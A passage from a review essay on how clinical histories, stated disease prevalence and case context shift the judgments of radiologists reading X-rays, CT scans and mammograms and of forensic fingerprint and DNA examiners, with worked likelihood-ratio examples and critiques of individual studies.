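In the largest of the early chest studies, *Incorporation of a clinical history into the interpretation process* (Cooperstein, Good and colleagues, Pittsburgh, 1990), four radiologists read 247 chest images on film and five read the same number on a workstation, both with and without histories. The histories made no significant difference to accuracy for any of the three conditions tested: nodules, collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and interstitial disease, which affects the tissue around the air sacs. Reading with the history took an average of 6.5 seconds longer.

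The difference in histories probably explains much of the contrast with Doubilet and Herman. Cooperstein and colleagues wanted histories that a computer could extract from patient records, so they used short, objective summaries, plus the referring doctor's statement when there was one. Such summaries often have little bearing on whether there is a nodule in the left lung, whereas Doubilet and Herman's suggestive histories pointed to the abnormality under test. Cooperstein and colleagues concluded that adding histories to image-reading systems should not be a major goal for these conditions. That is reasonable for the kind of history they used, but it doesn't follow for one that suggests what to look for.

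### Search, interpretation and threshold

A history might help by telling the reader where to look. *Clinical history and visual assessment of diagnostic tests in radiology* (Chilcote, 1990) describes eye-movement studies in which radiologists each left different parts of the film unsearched and kept returning to abnormalities they had already found. Many missed lesions are obvious in retrospect, so they were visible on the film. A history might also help the reader interpret a shadow they have noticed. Chilcote compares this to the drawing that can be either a vase or two faces, where a hint is enough to bring out the faces. Or the history may affect only how readily the reader reports a disease, without changing how they see the film.

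A larger area under the ROC curve doesn't show whether readers saw more on the film or simply added the history to what they saw. Lowering the threshold equally for every film leaves the area unchanged, but a true history increases it by lowering the threshold for films more likely to be abnormal and raising it for the others. Suppose a reader's area would be 0.76 from the film alone and also 0.76 from the history alone. On the bell-curve model, if the two are conditionally independent, a reader who combines them correctly reaches 0.84 without seeing anything new on the film. The increase in Song and colleagues' *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (1992), described earlier, is almost exactly this size, so either explanation could account for it. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice, because the readers always judged the films without the history first.

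Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues at the University of Iowa ran a series of experiments that come closer to separating the explanations. In the first, *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1986), six readers judged 43 chest cases with and without a suggested diagnosis. Correct suggestions improved detection. Plausible but wrong ones led to very few false positives, and readers still reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did without a suggestion. If suggestions worked mainly by lowering the threshold for reporting an abnormality, the wrong ones should have produced many more false positives. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that history improves perception as well as decision-making. However, Castillo and colleagues rated the study's quality 2 out of 9 and left it out of their synthesis because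 they considered its outcome measures unreliable.

A 1988 experiment by the same group, with six readers and 44 chest cases, found that a tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complex lesions but not simple nodules. Norman and colleagues take this as a hint that suggestions help readers combine several features into a diagnosis rather than search for any one of them, although they admit that the evidence is indirect. The result is also weak evidence against the search explanation, because being told to look for a nodule doesn't tell a reader where in the lungs to look. The analysis also used a lenient significance level of 0.1.

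The best of these tests came in 1994 and depended on timing. Nine readers judged 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens three times, with four months between readings. In one reading they knew only the child's age and sex. In another they received the clinical history before looking at the film, and in a third they received the same history after looking at it. Castillo and colleagues report the accuracy in each condition, measured by the area under the ROC curve:

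| Clinical history | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.675 |
| After viewing the film | 0.693 |
| Before viewing the film | 0.745 |

Readers did significantly better when they got the history before viewing the film than when they got it afterward or not at all. The small gain from getting it afterward was not significant. About three quarters of the gain from early history disappeared when it came late, even though readers had the same information by the end. This suggests that most of the benefit came from how readers examined the film, because a history that only raised their prior or lowered their threshold should have helped about as much after viewing as before.

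Another possible reason is that people tend to stick to an opinion they have already formed. A reader who has decided that a film is normal may give too little weight to a history that arrives afterwards. The missing gain would then reflect poor updating, and the experiment would be weaker evidence about perception. The timing also does not separate search from interpretation, because a history that arrives before viewing can affect both. Late histories can sometimes help. The CT study by Leslie and colleagues, discussed earlier, also supplied the request after a first report, and most of the resulting changes improved accuracy. But those were full reports, in which naming the cause of a finding matters, while the 1994 experiment measured only whether readers detected an abnormality.

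### Where it hurts

The site of a patient's pain helps separate effects on search from effects on threshold, because it indicates where an abnormality might be but gives little information about what it would look like. Berbaum's group had seven readers look for subtle fractures in 40 cases, with and without the location of the injury. Norman and colleagues report that knowing the location improved detection with no change in false positives. According to Chilcote, a follow-up comparing orthopaedic surgeons with radiologists found that the location helped both groups, but the surgeons depended on it much more and did worse than the radiologists without it. That fits the search explanation, since people with less practice at searching films should gain more from being told where to look.

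The two later fracture studies support the same conclusion. In the study by Rickett and colleagues, every reader missed fewer injuries when given the exact site. When Sarwar and colleagues marked the painful spot on a drawing, readers became more sensitive and slightly faster, taking 50 seconds per case instead of 53. A shorter search would save time, while it is not obvious that a lower threshold would. Doshi and colleagues (2017) gave two readers of abdominal CT scans a questionnaire in which patients described their symptoms, earlier operations and the location of their pain. One reader identified the cause of the pain in seven more cases out of 100, and the other in four more.

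A clue to location doesn't always help. In 1996, von Kummer and colleagues had six readers look for signs of stroke on 45 head CT scans, first without knowing which side of the body was weak and then, half an hour later, knowing it. The results did not differ significantly, even though weakness on one side usually means damage on the opposite side of the brain. The readers knew from the start that every patient had had a stroke, which left less for the clue to add, and after only half an hour they may have remembered their first answers.

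### Histories that are false

A true history helps even a reader who ignores the film, so some experimenters have used false ones. In *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*, Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003) had three radiologists in Iran read 100 brain scans in three rounds, at least a month apart. The radiologists had no clinical information in the first round, true information in the second, and in the third, false information that one of the researchers had made up. They thought the study was about how much readers agree with each other and with their own earlier readings.

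Out of 300 sets of readings, 87 diagnoses (29%) differed from the first round when readers had true information, and 72 (24%) differed when they had false information. Zhianpour and Janghorbani report that true information made diagnoses more accurate and false information made them less accurate. They counted 180 correct reports with no information, 267 with true information and 108 with false information.

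These totals can't all be right. They imply that all 87 changes with true information corrected a wrong report, and that all 72 changes with false information made a correct one wrong. But 39 readings changed in both rounds, so those 39 first reports would have to be both wrong and correct. The number of changed diagnoses is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures, but nobody read the scans twice with the same information, so it isn't clear how many diagnoses would have changed anyway. In Norman and colleagues' first experiment, radiologists read children's films twice, a week apart, with no history either time, and at least three of the five signs changed in half of all pairs of readings.

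Zhianpour and Janghorbani recommend that radiologists read each scan first without clinical information and then with it. This keeps a false history from influencing the first reading. Judging by the 1994 figures, though, it could also lose most of the benefit of a true history unless the radiologist searches the image again after reading the history.

False histories had much less effect in Berbaum's 1986 experiment than in Babcook and colleagues' bronchiolitis experiment. The films may explain the difference, since a false history can change how readers interpret a doubtful sign but has little effect when a film is clearly normal. Babcook and colleagues can't confirm this because they never attached a false history to a clear film, fearing that readers would guess what was going on.

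Readers can also respond to the same true history in opposite ways. In *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (2013), Test, Shah and colleagues had six radiologists read 100 children's chest films without histories and again six months later with them. The radiologists were looking for alveolar infiltrate, a white area that suggests bacterial pneumonia. With histories, three appeared more likely to report it and two less likely. When told that one film came from a three-year-old with a cough, difficulty breathing and crackles at the base of the left lung, four changed their answer to "infiltrate" and one changed to "no infiltrate". Test and colleagues suggest that some radiologists use a history to support a possible finding, while others use it to challenge one. The researchers couldn't determine who was right, because confirming pneumonia would require something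 as invasive as a lung biopsy.

### What the reviews conclude

Three systematic reviews come down in favour of giving readers the history. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, found 16 studies in which the same readers judged the same tests both ways. Clinical information improved accuracy overall and never reduced it significantly. Castillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020. In 2022, Yapp and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, of which 15 found better performance with a history, six found no significant change and one found worse performance, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*

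The reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Of the 20 studies in the review by Castillo and colleagues, 13 came out before Loy and Irwig finished their search, so the reviews probably share much of their evidence. Many of the studies are also small and of modest quality. Castillo and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the bronchiolitis experiment found. Their text lists it among the significant improvements, but their table records more false positives and a slight decrease in overall performance.

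Loy and Irwig's most useful finding is probably that the benefit was smaller in the ten studies with real clinical information than in the six with histories constructed by researchers. Doubilet and Herman's 46-point gain is therefore a poor guide to ordinary practice. The gain was more modest in an experiment with complete neurological histories, where the area under the ROC curve for 89 head CT scans rose from 0.944 to 0.977 (McNeil, 1983).

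Real requests can still make a substantial difference when the reader has a whole body to search. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022) had three radiologists read CT scans from 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. Three months later, the radiologists read the scans again with the information from the original requests, minus any suspected diagnosis. Detection of the primary tumour rose from 73% to 83%, and specificity from 92% to 98%. The least experienced reader, who had read CT for one year, improved most, from 64% to 81%. Accuracy rose from 63% to 89% for lung cancer but fell slightly for liver cancer. Here too, the readers always saw the history on the second reading, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

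### Which shifts the experiments can justify

A shift in judgment is best justified when readers learn from the history where to look and then find more real abnormalities without reporting more false ones, as in the fracture studies by Berbaum's group and by Sarwar and colleagues. The 1994 experiment adds good evidence that a history can improve how readers examine the film itself, although it can't show that every change they made was an improvement.

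When a history changes the diagnosis but not the findings, the direction of the shift is usually easy to justify, but its size is not. To check the size, researchers would need the history's likelihood ratio, and Loy and Irwig ask future studies to estimate the accuracy of clinical information. Comparing detection rates in patients with and without a suggestive history is no substitute. Mullins and colleagues (2002) found that radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the request mentioned stroke and 38% when it didn't. But the strokes that doctors suspected may have been larger and easier to see, so radiologists might have detected more of them even without reading the request.

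The extra signs of bronchiolitis reported on normal films are the most doubtful shift. Because the experimenters assigned the notes, the notes caused the difference. The experimenters knew which children had bronchiolitis, but they had no independent record of which signs were present on each film, so they couldn't tell whether the bronchiolitis note created false signs or the well-child note hid real ones. The readers had no reason to doubt the notes, so a mistaken sign doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. Such a mistake would still mislead a doctor who ordered an X-ray because a child had a fever and a cough, and then took "overinflated lungs" in the report as separate evidence of bronchiolitis.

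## Mammograms read with a history or an expected rate of disease

A report on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, usually leads to a decision about whether the woman needs more tests, so researchers can measure both the harms and the benefits of giving radiologists her history. Elmore and colleagues (1997) had ten radiologists read mammograms from the same 100 women twice, five months apart. For half of the women, the radiologists had a detailed history at the first reading and only the woman's age at the second. For the other half, the order was reversed. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer, and 64 had some abnormality on the mammogram.

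The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996), a press statement about the study, adds that the radiologists had between 18 months and 20 years of experience. They didn't know they would see the same films twice or what the study was measuring. The researchers called a history "alerting" if it mentioned a family history of breast cancer or something the woman had noticed, such as a lump or nipple discharge. They called all other histories "non-alerting".

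Knowing the history didn't change the radiologists' overall accuracy, but it did change how many tests they recommended. They recommended more tests for women without cancer when the history was alerting (p = 0.01), and fewer tests for women with cancer when it was non-alerting (p = 0.02).

Even a correct use of the history would produce some of both changes, although they look like errors. A lump makes cancer more likely, so a radiologist should order tests on weaker evidence from the film, and some of those tests will go to healthy women. The radiologist should also catch more cancers among women with lumps and send fewer healthy women without symptoms for tests. If the histories were informative and the radiologists weighed them properly, these gains should have outweighed the losses on average. Elmore and colleagues found no net gain, but their study included only 18 cancers. Catching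 or missing one changed a reader's sensitivity by more than five percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also selected the women partly by diagnosis, and a history may predict cancer better or worse in such a sample than in a clinic.

In the press statement, Elmore says that radiologists are "much less accurate" when they know the history. The paper's own results don't support that.

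The radiologists also saw five of the cases a third time with a false history designed to mislead them. On average, four of the ten shifted their diagnosis toward the false history, and one changed a recommendation about biopsy. As in the chest experiments, the radiologists had no reason to doubt the false histories, and some might have changed their minds at a third reading anyway.

Elmore and colleagues recommend that radiologists form a first impression of the film before they read the history. They would still supply the history, partly because a lump can determine which extra views the radiologist needs. Their experiment compared having a history with not having one, so it didn't test this advice. The 1994 experiment by Berbaum's group did test the order, on children's X-rays, and most of the benefit of a history disappeared when it came after the film.

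### Women who already have symptoms

*The influence of clinical information on the accuracy of diagnostic mammography* (Houssami, Irwig and colleagues, 2004) included many more cancers. It sampled women aged 25 to 55 at a clinic for breast symptoms, taking all 240 who turned out to have cancer and 240 of the same ages who didn't. Two radiologists read every mammogram without clinical information and then again with the type and site of the woman's symptoms. They never learned how suspicious the doctor who examined her had been.

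| | Without symptoms | With symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, sensitivity | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| First radiologist, specificity | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Second radiologist, sensitivity | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| Second radiologist, specificity | 87.9% | 89.2% |

The first radiologist found 11 more cancers and raised 4 more false alarms. The second found 4 more cancers and raised 3 fewer false alarms. Only the first radiologist's gain in sensitivity was statistically significant on its own, but the area under the ROC curve rose significantly for both, by about 2%.

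These results don't really contradict Elmore's. Every woman in the later study had symptoms, so the information couldn't alert the radiologists to some women and reassure them about others, as it could in Elmore's. It could show them where in the breast to look, which had also helped readers of fracture films. But the radiologists always read the films without the information first, so some of the 2% may come from practice.

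The improvement may also be worth less than it looks, because the doctor who receives the report already knows about the woman's symptoms.

### Counting the history once

In *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues propose a way to measure what the doctor does gain. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the earlier information and the true diagnosis for every patient.
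2. Have readers judge the new test without the earlier information (the blind reading) and with it (the informed reading).
3. Combine the earlier information with the blind reading, and measure how accurate the combination is.
4. Combine the earlier information with the informed reading, and measure that too.
5. Compare the two combinations.

The combination can be a simple rule, such as calling a patient positive if either source is positive, or a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates from the data how much weight to give each source. According to Irwig and colleagues, the better choice depends on the size of the study and how accurate the combinations are.

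In an invented example, 100 women with breast cancer and 100 without all have a scan. Eighty of the women with cancer have a lump, and so do 20 of the others. The scan looks suspicious in 50 women with cancer and 10 without, doubtful in 30 women in each group, and clear in the rest. Within each group, whether a woman has a lump is independent of how her scan looks.

A blind reader who reports only the suspicious scans as positive finds 50 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. An informed reader sees the same things on the scans, but also reports a doubtful scan as positive if the woman has a lump. The informed reader finds 24 more cancers and raises 6 more false alarms, and the area under the ROC curve rises from 0.70 to 0.79.

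Now suppose the doctor orders a biopsy for any woman with a lump or a positive reading. With the blind readings, 90 women with cancer and 28 without get a biopsy. With the informed readings, the same women do, because the extra women the informed reader reports as positive all have lumps.

The next table adds two more readers who know whether each woman has a lump. The third reader ignores the scan and reports a positive whenever there is a lump. The fourth uses the lump to search the scan more carefully. This reader finds the same cancers as the second reader but raises 2 false alarms among the women with lumps instead of 8. The combined areas come from ranking the women by how strongly each combination of lump and reading favours cancer.

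| Reader | Area for the reading alone | Area for the reading and the lump combined |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Uses the lump to settle doubtful scans | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Ignores the scan and reports the lump | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uses the lump to search the scan better | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All three informed readers do better than the blind one when judged by the reading alone. But only the fourth reader gives the doctor anything extra, and the third leaves the doctor worse off because the report no longer contains the scan's evidence. Irwig and colleagues warn that a simple comparison can suggest that prior information helped when it actually did harm.

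In their own ultrasound data, described earlier, the method greatly reduced the apparent 4.6% gain from having the mammogram on view.

The method shows what a doctor could achieve by combining the sources well. A hurried doctor may combine them badly or not at all, so a report that takes the history into account could still lead to better decisions. The weights in a logistic regression are also fitted to the study's own data, and in a small study this can make the combination look more accurate than it would be with new patients. Still, the objection applies to most of the experiments on clinical histories, including the one by Houssami and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the mammogram readings alone.

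### Knowing only how common the disease is

Some context indicates only whether the disease is common or rare in the patient's group, without describing any symptom or where to look. By the best-threshold formula, the reader should still lower their threshold when the disease is common and raise it when the disease is rare.

Readers can pick up the rate of disease from the cases themselves. Egglin and Feinstein (1996) had radiologists read two sets of pulmonary angiograms, which are X-rays of the lung's arteries taken to find blood clots. Sensitivity was 60% in the set with the lower rate of disease and 75% in the set with the higher rate. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a similar result for wrist fractures and describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the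 displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

A colleague's note can have the same effect. Willis (2012), in *Empirical evidence that disease prevalence may affect the performance of diagnostic tests*, analysed 967 X-rays from a British emergency department, where radiographers put a red dot on any film they thought abnormal before a junior doctor read it. The radiologist who checked the films later judged 77% of those with a dot to be abnormal, compared with 13% of those without. The junior doctors knew that a dot made an abnormality more likely, but not by how much.

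| | Red dot | No red dot |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 78% |
| Specificity | 56% | 92% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive reading | 2.2 | 10.2 |

Willis concludes that the doctors probably lowered their threshold when they saw a dot. His evidence is that the diagnostic odds ratio was almost the same with a dot (37) as without one (36). This ratio measures discrimination by dividing the likelihood ratio of a positive reading by that of a negative one. However, the figure of 37 is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4 to 101.

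The dotted and undotted films were also different films. Radiographers presumably put dots on the most obvious abnormalities, which any doctor would find, and on normal films that looked odd, which might fool any doctor. This selection could raise sensitivity and lower specificity among the dotted films even if no doctor changed their threshold.

If the threshold did move, it moved in a useful direction. The doctors made 32 errors on the dotted films and 74 on the undotted ones. With the sensitivity and specificity they had on undotted films, they would have made about 41 errors on the dotted ones. With the sensitivity and specificity they had on dotted films, they would have made about 291 errors on the undotted ones, nearly all false alarms.

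Whatever caused the difference, anyone who combines the dot with the doctor's reading needs the likelihood ratio for dotted films. A dot alone puts the odds of an abnormality at 3.4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 10.2, the ratio for undotted films, gives a 97% probability of an abnormality after a positive reading. But of the 181 dotted films that the doctors called abnormal, 159 (88%) were abnormal.

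### Test cases in a screening service

Disease is rarest in screening, where a missed case is especially serious. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Half showed cancer, and the other half came from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. This raised the service's cancer rate only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing that it wasn't a real patient. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours.

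The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session where half of the cases had cancer. False positives rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The two conditions differed in more than the rate of disease, since the radiologists in the session knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) offers some support, since nine radiologists read the same screening mammograms better in the clinic than in a laboratory. It would hardly be possible to change only the rate. If half of the women in a screening clinic had cancer, the radiologists would notice at once, and a laboratory session with a rate near 1% would need thousands of normal films.

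A higher threshold probably doesn't explain all of the extra misses. On the bell-curve model, d′ was about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. A change in threshold alone that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false positives from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. That comparison is rough because there were only 50 normal cases. Seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed were found by all six radiologists in the session, which also suggests that the clinic overlooked some cancers rather than judging them too doubtful to report.

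Whether the higher threshold was a mistake depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 30 of them (0.3%) have cancer. Going from the clinic's error rates to the session's would find about 5 more cancers and send about 700 more healthy women for tests, or roughly 130 for each extra cancer. That is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 130 times as bad as a needless recall. If half of the 10,000 women had cancer, the same change would find 900 more cancers and cause 350 more false alarms, a trade that hardly anyone would object to.

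Evans and colleagues accept that radiologists who demand stronger evidence in screening are responding to the fact that few of their patients have cancer. They worry that this response comes from a general human habit of treating rare things as unlikely, which takes no account of how bad it is to miss a cancer. A radiologist who instead searches less carefully because cancer is rare may miss cancers without sparing as many healthy women a false alarm as a higher threshold would.

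### Telling readers to expect more disease

Experimenters can also vary the stated rate while keeping the films the same. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest films twice and asked them to look for lesions. Fifteen of the films were abnormal, but before each reading the radiologists were told that the number was 9, 15 or 22, or were given no number. The stated number did not significantly affect accuracy in the ROC analysis.

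A correct response to the stated rate should produce the same result as ignoring it, because moving the threshold equally for every film leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged.

The radiologists looked at each film for longer when they expected more disease, so they clearly didn't ignore the stated rate. Across this study and a similar one, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, readers averaged 8–10 seconds on each normal film at the lowest stated rate and 17–18 seconds at the highest. Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists and also found longer searches when the clinical information suggested more disease. In Reed's experiment the extra time brought no measurable gain in accuracy, although it makes sense to search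 longer when there is more to find.

In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), thirteen trainee radiologists watched the same ten videos of the inside of the colon three times. They couldn't pause or rewind the videos, so they couldn't search for longer. Before each round, they heard that 20%, 50% or 80% of the population the videos came from had an abnormality. Five of the videos showed a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The trainees spotted 71% of the polyps at a stated rate of 20%, 86% at 50% and 75% at 80%. The difference between the 20% and 50% rounds was statistically significant, but if expectation had caused it, detection should have stayed high at 80%. Two harder-to-see polyps probably accounted for most of the variation.

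Radiologists usually infer the rate of disease from the type of patient and are rarely given a percentage. In Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues' *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists looked for lung nodules on 47 chest films, 10 of which had one. Each radiologist read the films under two of three descriptions: patients with a previous cancer, visa applicants, or no history.

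The ten radiologists who compared the first two descriptions had a median specificity of 54% for "previous cancer" and 70% for "visa applicant" (p = 0.02). The "previous cancer" description therefore led to about six more false alarms among the 37 normal films. Sensitivity hardly changed, at 70% and 65% respectively. Real patients who have had cancer are more likely to have a nodule, so a lower threshold for them is reasonable. Here the films were the same whatever the description, so a lower threshold could bring little benefit.

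This evidence is weak, too. The other two comparisons showed no significant difference, and a p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence when it is the lowest of three. Littlefair and colleagues' tables also list identical results for several readers in groups that supposedly contained different people, so either the groups overlapped or the tables contain mistakes.

### Shifts in the wrong direction

An earlier study had 14 readers look for nodules, interstitial disease and collapsed lungs at five different rates of disease, and found that the rate had no effect on the area under the ROC curve. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) re-examined the readers' confidence ratings. On average, readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when fewer of the films had one, although a lower rate of disease can't justify more suspicion of the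 same film. Their confidence rose by about the same amount for normal and abnormal films, which explains why the area hadn't changed.

Feedback may explain why this result conflicts with those of Egglin and of Evans. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the scale fell from 50% to 10%, and nobody told them. They became less willing to call doubtful dots blue when they learned after each dot whether they had been right, but more willing when they got no feedback. Their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed in either case.

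Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, assume they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms. Radiologists in a laboratory usually don't learn whether each answer was right, while those in a clinic eventually hear about some of the women they recall. This difference fits the conflicting results, but nobody has tested it by giving radiologists feedback in one condition and not in another. Lyu and colleagues propose adding a few cases with known diagnoses to a radiologist's normal work and giving feedback on those.

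There is little research on this. In a systematic review, Boone and colleagues (2012) searched 11,247 abstracts and found only 12 studies on how the circumstances of a reading affect diagnosis. Only three of those varied the rate of disease, and two of the three kept it well below the levels researchers often use in experiments. The review found no studies on the effect of hiding the rate from readers.

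This gap affects far more than the study of context, because most experiments on medical images include a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic would see. If the figures from Evans and colleagues are typical, an experiment in which half of the women have cancer would show radiologists finding 88% of cancers, while the same radiologists and their colleagues find 70% at work.

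## A fingerprint examiner who knows about a confession

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, with a clean print taken from a suspect. The examiner reports a match, a non-match or too little information to decide. As with an unclear chest X-ray, what the examiner knows about the case can affect the answer. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American, and several other experts confirmed the match.

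*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used this mistake to test five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in a real case in 2000, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for a judgment based only on the prints. The examiners had agreed months earlier to be tested at some point in the following year, but they didn't know that this was the test. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

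One examiner again reported a match. Three now reported a definite non-match, and one reported too little information to decide.

Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, and there was no control group to show how many would have changed their minds anyway. *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts* (Dror and Rosenthal, 2008) estimates that examiners repeat their earlier conclusions 89% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their conclusions is only about 1 in 1,500, so the story about the FBI almost certainly had an effect.

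It was also an unusually strong story. If it had been true, the prints would have come from different people, and an examiner who cared only about identifying their source correctly should have answered "non-match". But the colleague had asked what the prints showed, which the story couldn't change.

Dror's group then tested six examiners with more ordinary information. Each examiner judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Four pairs came with no case information, and the other four came with information suggesting the earlier decision was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

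| Earlier decision | Changed without case information | Changed with case information |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Non-match | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Examiners changed four of 24 decisions with the information and two of 24 without it. If the information had no effect, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about two thirds of the time. In all four changes made with the information, the examiner abandoned an earlier match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an alibi can make an examiner give up a correct match, and no evidence that a confession can produce a false match.

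There is better evidence that incriminating information can mislead untrained people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 paper, participants compared an unknown criminal's face with the faces of three candidates. They thought whichever candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes looked more like the criminal, even though the experimenters had assigned the criminal records at random.

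Even DNA evidence is open to interpretation when a sample mixes several people's DNA. *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* (Curley, Munro and colleagues, 2019) describes a study by Dror and Hampikian of a gang rape case in which one attacker had testified against another man in return for a lighter sentence. The original examiners reported that they couldn't exclude the man as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same material to 17 examiners who knew nothing about the testimony. Twelve excluded him, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original report. The testimony may explain the difference, but the 17 also disagreed with each other, so the original result could partly reflect who did the analysis.

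### Task-relevant information

The US National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* (2015) recommends that examiners rely only on information relevant to their task. Its formal definition uses three symbols. P is the proposition that the suspect left the print, NP is the proposition that someone else did, and E is the set of features that the examiner can observe in the prints. Information is *task-relevant* if it could help the examiner assess either

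p(E | P) or p(E | NP),

the probability of those features under each proposition. Information that has no bearing on either probability is task-irrelevant.

The likelihood ratio of the evidence is the first probability divided by the second. The definition therefore includes context that affects how strongly the prints count as evidence, but not context that affects only the prior.

The surface a print came from is in the first group. A finger pressed against a curved bottle can leave a mark that differs slightly from the same finger's print on flat card. If the examiner knows about the curve, a small discrepancy is less surprising under P. A confession is in the second group. Whether or not the suspect confessed, the two prints should be similar if he left the print and different if he didn't. The confession makes P more likely without changing what the prints should look like under P or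 NP. The Commission treats a criminal record, an alibi and a DNA match in the same way. It also excludes another examiner's finding that the suspect left a print on a different object at the scene.

However, a confession can contain relevant details. If the suspect says that the bottle was wet and slipped in his hand, that could explain a smear, so it bears on p(E | P). Someone could tell the examiner that the bottle may have been wet and slipped, without mentioning who said so.

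The definition also assumes the features in E are already established. On a poor print, much of the examiner's work is deciding whether a faint mark is a feature at all. An expectation can do the most harm at this step, but context can also help, as knowing the exact site of pain helped readers find fractures. The Commission's formula gives little guidance on information that changes what the examiner notices.

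Forensic analysts disagree about what is relevant. Gardner, Kelley and colleagues (2019), in *What do Forensic Analysts Consider Relevant to their Decision Making?*, asked 183 analysts in four fields to classify 16 kinds of information as essential, irrelevant or something they would review if available. The analysts agreed unanimously on three of the 64 combinations of field and information, and directly contradicted each other on 45. But most analysts other than crime scene investigators considered personal information about suspects and victims irrelevant.

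### The criminalist's paradox

Thompson imagines an examiner who can't decide whether a smudged print matches a suspect's. The examiner then learns that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Since most confessions are true, examiners who do this will be right more often. But they will also report more false matches, which makes each match weaker evidence for the jury. Thompson calls this the *criminalist's paradox*.

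The value of a reported match is its likelihood ratio, here the share of true matches that the examiner reports divided by the false positive rate. Thompson supposes that the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 for an examiner who knows nothing about the case. If the examiner reports 90% of true matches, the likelihood ratio is 9,000. If learning about the confession raises the false positive rate to 2 in 10,000, the ratio falls by half, to 4,500. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the ratio falls by 90%, to 900.

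Thompson's calculation holds the rate of true matches fixed, but an examiner who lowers their threshold will also report more true matches. The next table accounts for this, using invented numbers. It assumes that 1,000 suspects confess to touching an object, that 950 of them did, and that examiners report only "match" or "non-match".

| Examiner | Matches among the 950 who touched it | Matches among the 50 who didn't | Reports that are correct | Likelihood ratio of a match |
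|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know about the confession | 570 | 1 | 62% | 30 |
| Uses the confession to settle doubtful prints | 855 | 10 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Never looks at the prints and always reports a match | 950 | 50 | 95% | 1 |

The third examiner is right most often, but the report is worthless. It does the most damage to the 50 people whose confessions were false, who most need independent evidence.

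Thompson gives two reasons why the jury would be misled. First, the jury also hears about the confession, so it counts the confession twice, as the clinician did with the patient's history in the earlier example. Second, errors can support each other. Josiah Sutton, a Texan, was wrongly convicted of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that he could have contributed to the sample. The analyst already knew about the identification, and the victim knew about the DNA result when she testified. Later DNA tests excluded him.

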